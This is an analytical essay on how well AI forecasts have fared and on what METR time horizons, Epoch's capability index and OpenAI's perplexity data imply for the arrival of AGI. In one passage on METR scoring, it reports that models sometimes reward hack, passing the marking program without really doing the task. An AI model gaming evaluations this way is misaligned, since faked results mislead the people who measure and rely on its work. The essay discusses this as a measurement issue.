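Lists of failed predictions are also biased towards people who expected progress too soon. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), which Keenable calls a curated sample rather than a census, gives one failed forecast each from 23 people, and all but one of them expected something too soon. People who say that AI will never do something aren't on the list because they set no deadline to miss. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a little uncharitable. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second,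 "either now or in the near future". He named no year, but the Archive counts him as wrong by 2021.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is fairer, because it publishes the test it uses for each forecast and records hits as well as misses. But it collects "the loudest public predictions", which are unlikely to be typical. By September, five of its eleven forecasts had come due and one had come true. That one was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Archive lists him twice among its failures, once for guessing in 2001 that a self-improving AI would take off around 2008 or 2010, so either website alone gives a one-sided view of his record.

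### The early failures

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected in 1970 to see a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes all three predictions. These men knew more about AI than almost anyone alive. They had no AI company to sell, so something other than a shareholding must have misled them, most likely seeing early programs do a few things that people find hard.

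*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, rather than on anecdotes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected the predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to make the work seem important but too late for the predictor to be proved wrong during his career. The fifteen predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but found little support for it. The predicted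 date fell within five years of the predictor's expected death in only 12 of the 55 cases where they could estimate a lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, but they took it to record who was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Both men accepted the correction. Armstrong regrouped the data and found that 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

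People who work on AGI seem to expect it sooner, which would happen if people who already expected it soon chose that work. We can't tell from this whose dates are better. Armstrong and Sotala's more general argument still holds despite the error. Experts get good at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, but so far the only way to check a date for AGI has been to wait for it to pass.

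Forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers have moved earlier over time, contrary to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the year by which researchers saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. In eight years the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18.

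Those surveys are only a rough guide. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the latest one replied. The date for every occupation was still decades later, at 2098. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because they now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions the opposite risk, that surveys of AI researchers over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. It is hard to tell which bias is larger, but neither would easily explain why the answers moved by 19 years.

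### Hinton, Amodei, Altman and Musk

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. His forecast seems to have failed, because in 2021 AI was still an aid for narrow parts of the job. AI Forecast Ledger also marks him wrong, but on the grounds that the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That headcount tests his career advice rather than his forecast, because radiologists also do other work, and hospitals might need more of them even if software read scans better.

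Amodei made his best-known forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, and that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. As a claim about programmers worldwide, the 90 percent forecast was plainly wrong by September 2025, when the six months ended.

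His own company came much closer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That was fourteen months after his forecast, at a company that sells the tool and has every reason to use it, so he was late even there unless the actual figure was 90% or more. Still, his forecast was more accurate than a forecast of 20% would have been, and few people outside the industry would have guessed even that much in early 2025.

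Sam Altman hedged more, writing in January 2025 that during the year "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. The part about joining the workforce is arguable. By September 2025 programmers were paying for Anthropic's coding agent at a rate of more than $500 million a year, but an agent that OpenAI released in July to do ordinary errands on the web struggled to find regular users. The part about output looks wrong, since nobody has found a large effect on the economy even a year later.

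The clearest miss is Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Nearly four months after that date, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was only about an hour and a half.

Another forecast can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", its term for something close to AGI, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this precisely enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that its newest released model was not close to replacing its research staff, which makes Redwood's low estimate look sensible.

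Todd finds that what company leaders said would happen in six months has tended to happen in six to 18, and he offers this as a rule for correcting such promises. He worked it out after seeing the results, and it concerns promises made only a few months ahead. If the rule is stretched to cover Amodei's January 2026 forecast of "1–2 years", multiplying by one to three, AI that builds its successor by itself would arrive between January 2027 and January 2032. Somebody who accepts the rule could therefore believe the short-timeline claim or reject it.

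### Forecasters who expected too little

The strongest evidence of underestimation comes from tournaments, because the organisers recorded the questions and probabilities beforehand. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that have since come due. Three of them concerned AI scores on benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Superforecasters gave the results that AI achieved chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while the experts did better, with 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The experts also came closer on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025,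 which happened that July. They gave it an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%.

Better language models raise all of these scores at once, so the four events weren't independent, and it is fairer to count one big surprise than four. Treating them as independent would exaggerate the forecasters' error, because it would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 using the experts'. Even so, a forecaster who took AI seriously in 2022 should have put the chance of AI improving this fast at much more than 10%.

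The Institute later set up the standing panel whose median forecast for AGI is 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders warn of. Some proved too low within months. Late in 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

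This was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Institute's article. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. Experts who had expected five years of progress were wrong by a handful of problems, each worth nearly seven percentage points.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI model can complete with 80% reliability. The best horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude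 Mythos Preview. That was close to the median forecast for the end of the year, with more than seven months to go.

Mathematics surprised people most. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and doing so could take years. If it stands, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such a result, which Marcus called "pure fantasy".

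Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". He also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more than most of the panel expected. The best models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

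He gives two reasons for his mistakes, and both probably apply to other forecasters too. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new, but the new rate held. He also misread percentages. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, because in both cases the model has doubled the number of problems it can solve. A forecaster who sees the score gain two points in a few months and expects two more will forecast far too low a score.

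Todd's scoring deserves some suspicion. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports his case. He also looked at 18 months when progress happened to be fast. But he counts his own errors too, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which isn't arguing for that position, reached the same finding using different questions.

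Some people did predict benchmark scores accurately. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked its newsletter readers and followers on X to forecast AI progress that year, and 421 replied. Half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which a human expert scores 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best model reached 1.13. A person who took fast progress seriously could evidently have predicted much of 2025's progress.

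### The grading of AI 2027

The most detailed forecast that can already be partly checked is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the programming at a leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The team chose 2027 because it seemed the single most likely year, but several newspapers took the scenario for a confident prediction. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that 2027 was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

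Kokotajlo already had something of a reputation from a 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like. Scott Alexander praises the essay's accuracy in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though he also helped write AI 2027. He lists some misses too. Kokotajlo predicted that America would limit chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear.

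In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, it compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, which means a year of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen and a half months.

AI 2027 slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue but overestimated how much AI would speed up research. It also predicted that the best model would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, but the top score was 74.5%. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and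 research staff.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category to stop those from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The forecasters were grading their own work, but they chose a method that made them look worse than others they considered. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) repeated the exercise and concluded that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. That is a very good result so far for a story that many readers dismissed as science fiction, but all its strange parts are still to come and can't yet be graded.

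Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have changed their own forecasts considerably. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median date for AGI as around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. During 2025 it moved from 2027 to 2030. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by that November. Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat.

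Then both men reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. A company reaches the group's "Automated Coder" milestone when it would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By August, their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, assuming companies go as fast as they technically can. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows the same reversal, with dates pushed back during 2025 and brought forward during 2026. The group moved its dates earlier again after METR's report of November 2026.

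It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but a forecaster who can guess the direction of her next revision should already have made it. All of Lifland's recorded revisions between 2021 and April 2025 were towards an earlier date, which suggests that he was accepting the evidence too slowly. Since then his forecast has moved in both directions, which looks healthier. It also shows that the evidence only loosely constrains the date, since a few months of ordinary news can move a careful forecaster's median by two or three years. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

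### Ability and its effects

The commentator Richard Hanania thinks that people who expected AI to get much better very fast were right, and that this makes the missing growth and job losses more puzzling. Perhaps forecasts of what AI can do run too slow and forecasts of what it will do to society run too fast. Hinton's radiologists fit this, and so does Kokotajlo's propaganda. A wider set of forecasts is less tidy:

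| What people forecast | Reported by | Median forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
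| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem, 2025 | Epoch AI | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Todd | 4% | 5.7% | Too slow |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Todd | None | None | About right |

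Revenue has exceeded forecasts, though it measures something outside the laboratory. Even people who expected AGI by 2030 guessed only about half of the actual figure. AI's abilities have also fallen short of some predictions, including forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and the larger claims of Simon and Musk. Most forecasters never expected a large effect on the economy by now, so its absence counts against only a few prominent predictions.

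Founders and executives have tended to predict both AI's abilities and its effects too early, while panels of outsiders have tended to predict its abilities too late. The accuracy of forecasts about effects also seems to depend on what has to change. Sales and everyday use, which grow whenever one more person or firm decides to try AI, have exceeded expectations. Replacing a profession or shifting what voters worry about requires many people to act together, and forecasts of these changes have been too early. This pattern rests on a couple of dozen forecasts, many from the same survey, and a few surprises in 2027 could change it.

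The outsiders were too optimistic about some other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, the same superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by a factor of at least thirty. So their low forecasts for AI came from something particular to AI, perhaps the speed of its trends, and not from a general pessimism that could be corrected for in all their technology forecasts.

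### From test scores to AGI

There is little evidence that people who were right about benchmarks deserve more trust about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the questions that had come due and their views on long-term dangers, including those from AI. In the AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030 were very slightly less accurate about benchmarks than those who expected it later.

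Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly and still hold that view if he thinks benchmarks measure a small part of what a worker does. If both men predict a quick rise and it happens, the result is no reason to prefer one man's AGI forecast over the other's.

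The scores do weaken late forecasts that depended on slow progress on benchmarks. Lifland, who used to hold such a forecast, wrote in July 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests, and he moved his median for AGI ten years earlier. Members of the Institute's panel who gave 2050 partly because they expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro to take until 2030 should also move their dates earlier, but nobody can calculate by how much. Their forecast for that score was off by five years, and because no AGI has ever existed, there is no way to convert an error on a programming test into an error on AGI.

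In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters, both experts and superforecasters, failed to beat a simple rule that extended each current trend, though many of the questions concerned slow-moving things that suit such a rule. A forecaster can extend a trend to predict when a benchmark score will pass 90%, but not when AGI will arrive, because no known score on any benchmark marks its arrival.

The Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher are somewhat easier to forecast, because a company could see itself approaching them and correct its forecasts on the way. For AGI in the full sense, the tournament has one question that comes due in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance. The superforecasters, the group that AI had already surprised most, gave it 1%.

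## What the measured trends imply

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that simply extended each current trend. Someone who wants a date for AGI might therefore skip the experts and extend the trends in AI itself. The argument would go like this:

1. A measure of AI ability has grown at a steady rate for years.
2. The measure tracks the abilities that matter for AGI.
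3. Whatever has caused the growth will continue until the end of 2028.
4. Some value of the measure amounts to AGI, and the trend reaches that value by then.
5. So AGI is likely, or has a substantial chance, by the end of 2028.

The evidence for fast growth is good, although people disagree about the rate. Any particular threshold for AGI is much harder to defend.

### How METR builds a time horizon

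METR's time horizon is the measure people extrapolate most often. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Each model attempts every task six times, and a program marks the results.

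METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^k]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and k that best fit the model's results.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a task as long only if it is one piece of work in which the later steps depend on the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could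 do them in an hour.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), gives most of the series up to February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* adds one model that METR measured on an older set of tasks. On 20 November, METR published new results on a set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The result in the last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

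| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (upper limit over 20 hours; older tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
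| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week (new tasks) |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 600-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a little over nine doublings in three and a half years, or one every four and a half months.

### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose AI that can do a year's work as a single task would count as AGI, or at least be able to take over AI research. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours and so almost exactly seven doublings away. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates are near four months. Counting from March 2026, the year-long task arrives on these dates:

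| Time per doubling | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | April 2029 |
| 196 days | December 2029 | March 2031 |

Only three of these six dates fall before the end of 2028. Choosing between 89 and 196 days alone moves the 50% date by two years, though both numbers come from the same data.

The faster rates have more support, because progress did speed up. Epoch AI finds that its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes came at about the time companies started making reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Companies also began training these models heavily with reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Part of the speedup may be temporary, because a company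 that uses little of its computing for reinforcement learning can raise that share very quickly, but once the share is large, the computing used for it can grow only as fast as the total.

November's results allow a rough check. The increase from 16 hours in March to 40 hours in September is 1.3 doublings, or one every four months and a little more. Faisal reports METR's new doubling time as 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours in September, models would reach year-long tasks in May 2028 at that rate, or in July 2028 at four months per doubling. The projected date has hardly changed after half a year of new models.

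Requiring 80% success delays the date when a model could do year-long tasks, because Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than nine doublings short of the 2,000 hours in a working year. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, since it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. But a logistic curve that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours reaches 99% at about four minutes. If that were right and the horizon doubled every four months, a model would not do year-long tasks with 99% reliability until early 2031.

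METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but they can diverge for months. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The Decoder gives 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's on the same older tasks. The 80% horizon thus barely changed between the two models, then jumped to three hours within months.

Which success rate matters depends on how serious a failure would be. A research team that can easily check results might use a model that fails half the time, because the team can run the task again, but nobody would accept that failure rate in software that controls a power station.

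### Noise, bias and cheating

The upper end of METR's scale depends on few tasks. In January, METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left few tasks that could show the limit of its ability. David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy". If ability doubles every four months, a true horizon of 5 hours instead of 12 would make every date calculated from it five months later, and a true horizon of 66 hours would make those dates ten months earlier.

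In its progress report for February 2026, METR described even the larger set as nearly saturated, and it labels readings above 16 hours as unreliable. The tasks it added in November help, but paying several experts to spend months on a test is expensive, and METR uses estimates where it has no reliable human times. As the horizon gets longer, it will probably depend more on guesses about how long a person would take.

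Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, doubts that we can learn anything of substance from the chart. He says that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic because a program scores them, nobody else is involved and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR concedes much of the point about realism. It also thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project they are working on. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, says the difference between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the particular field could be as much as tenfold.

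An error that multiplies every task's length by the same number would have a limited effect on the forecast. If all the human times are ten times too long, so is every horizon, but the doubling time stays the same. The projected date for a year-long task then falls 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, later than July 2028. That is enough to put it outside the window, but not to show that AGI is decades away. Witkin's criticism is more serious if the error grows with the length of the task, which seems quite possible. A month's work usually involves more judgment and more dealing with other people than an hour's work, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

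Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. Models sometimes satisfy the marking program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and reviewers then decide how to score them. A model that passes 16 of the 31 long tasks, six of them by cheating, has a success rate on those tasks of 52% if METR counts those six as passes and 32% if it doesn't. On a curve as steep as Mythos Preview's, that difference changes the horizon by a factor of about 2.6, equivalent to more than five months of progress.

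Counting cheats as failures is the better choice for a forecast about automating work, because a faked result is useless. But it may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Both ways of counting are defensible, so a forecaster should at least use the same one for old and new models.

### The capability index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a partly separate check because it combines many benchmarks. GPT-4, which led the index for about a year after March 2023, scores about 126. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year.

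Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months, which agrees with METR's trend. Both measures rely heavily on tasks that a machine can score, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, the best model at the end of 2028 will score about 201. That model would be almost as far ahead of GPT-6 Astra as Astra is ahead of GPT-4, which had a time horizon of four minutes. This is a good reason not to assume that models at the end of 2028 will have the same limits as today's. But the projection isn't a forecast of AGI, because nobody knows what a model with a score of 201 could do in a hospital or a court.

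The best score may already have risen faster than the trend. Epoch AI's model database lists a top score of 173 on its page *GPT-5 mini*. That would be a gain of seven points in about three months, twice the usual rate. But single scores are imprecise. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about as wide as the gain.

The same page lists best scores of 96% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 100% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, so the index needs a steady supply of new tests. Epoch can add harder benchmarks and link them to the old ones through models that have taken both, which lets the index continue after models reach the top score on a benchmark. But the highest scores on the index then depend on a few recent benchmarks, and thezvi notes that Epoch's own reviews found severe problems in some commonly used ones.

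The choice of benchmarks also affects which model leads. Astra scores 170 when Epoch uses only mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A high score also doesn't mean a model can do a job as well as an employee. Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for staff (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

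### What OpenAI's perplexity data add

In November OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before any training in reasoning or conversation.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a perfect score is zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, which correspond to probabilities of 40% and 47%. Pachocki says OpenAI began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics after it moved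 to this recent model.

Those look like small gains for such a large difference in ability. One reason is that some of the text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how much. As a model's score nears that limit, a smaller fall may reflect a larger improvement. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then fell steeply (an improvement) during 2026. Over those three years, METR's time horizon grew from four minutes to about six hours. So a trend in one measure can stop while AI keeps improving by other means, in this case mostly through reasoning and the training that follows pretraining. In 2026 pretraining began to contribute again. Pachocki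 credits most of this to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

The data warrant caution. The text is OpenAI's internal code, so it provides little direct evidence about law or medicine. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and the graph may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little suitable test data. Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for one of its own models on the same text with the same tokens, close to the figure for the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that more than one company can use the scale, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's method of measurement explains the trend.

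### No agreed finishing line

A time horizon of one working year is a convenient threshold, but there is little other reason to choose it. Lifland and colleagues write that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to their Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. An AI might be able to do very long tasks from clear instructions and still be unable to replace a company's programmers, who also decide what to build and notice when a plan is going wrong.

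Because the growth is exponential, the choice of threshold matters less than one might expect. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months from March 2026, it reaches a month in spring 2027, a year in July 2028 and ten years in August 2029. A tenfold error in the threshold therefore shifts the date by only 13 months. This is the best argument for taking the extrapolation seriously despite its flaws, but it fails if AGI requires an ability that doesn't come with handling longer tasks.

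The trend might also accelerate. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. Even an unlimited number would take only 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite threshold by July 2029. That can't happen, but it shows why small disagreements about the curve lead to very different forecasts. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than an accelerating curve of this kind. That finding doesn't settle whether AI's help with research will now accelerate the trend. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

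Lifland and colleagues have looked for measures with a clearer threshold. They now also extrapolate AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers, which is the method they prefer. All three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder. They find this somewhat encouraging, though the agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the thresholds.

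AGI in the full sense must be able to do more than software work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some profession is a hundredth of its horizon in software and doubles just as fast, that profession is 27 months behind. AI that could do year-long software tasks in July 2028 could then do only 20-hour tasks in that profession, and would not reach year-long ones until autumn 2030. Extending METR's trend therefore supports a date for automating AI research much better than it supports one for AGI.

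Even in software, test tasks are easier than real work. OpenAI found that in October its agents completed only 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam calculates that the agents are 80% reliable only on tasks that would take a person up to about 16 minutes.

### Computing, money and power

Keeping the doubling time steady takes more and more effort. AI companies have done it by using much more computing for each generation of models and by finding ways to get more out of the same computing. If growth in computing or these efficiency gains slow down, the dates in the table are too early.

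Funding looks fairly secure for the next two years. Of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic alone has committed, only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. If it paid the rest evenly over the following five years, a period chosen only for illustration, it would spend about $166 billion a year, more than twice the first year's amount.

But growth this fast can't last long. If Anthropic tripled its spending every year from $70.7 billion, it would need $636 billion in the year to September 2029, which is 19 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. It would have to increase its sales enormously or find investors to cover the difference.

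Chips and electricity impose slower limits, because chip factories, power stations and large grid connections take years to build. Most of the computing that AI companies will use in 2027 and 2028 therefore depends on projects already under way. A sudden shortage before the end of 2028 is fairly unlikely, barring a war or a financial crash, but if one occurred, a company couldn't quickly overcome it by spending more.

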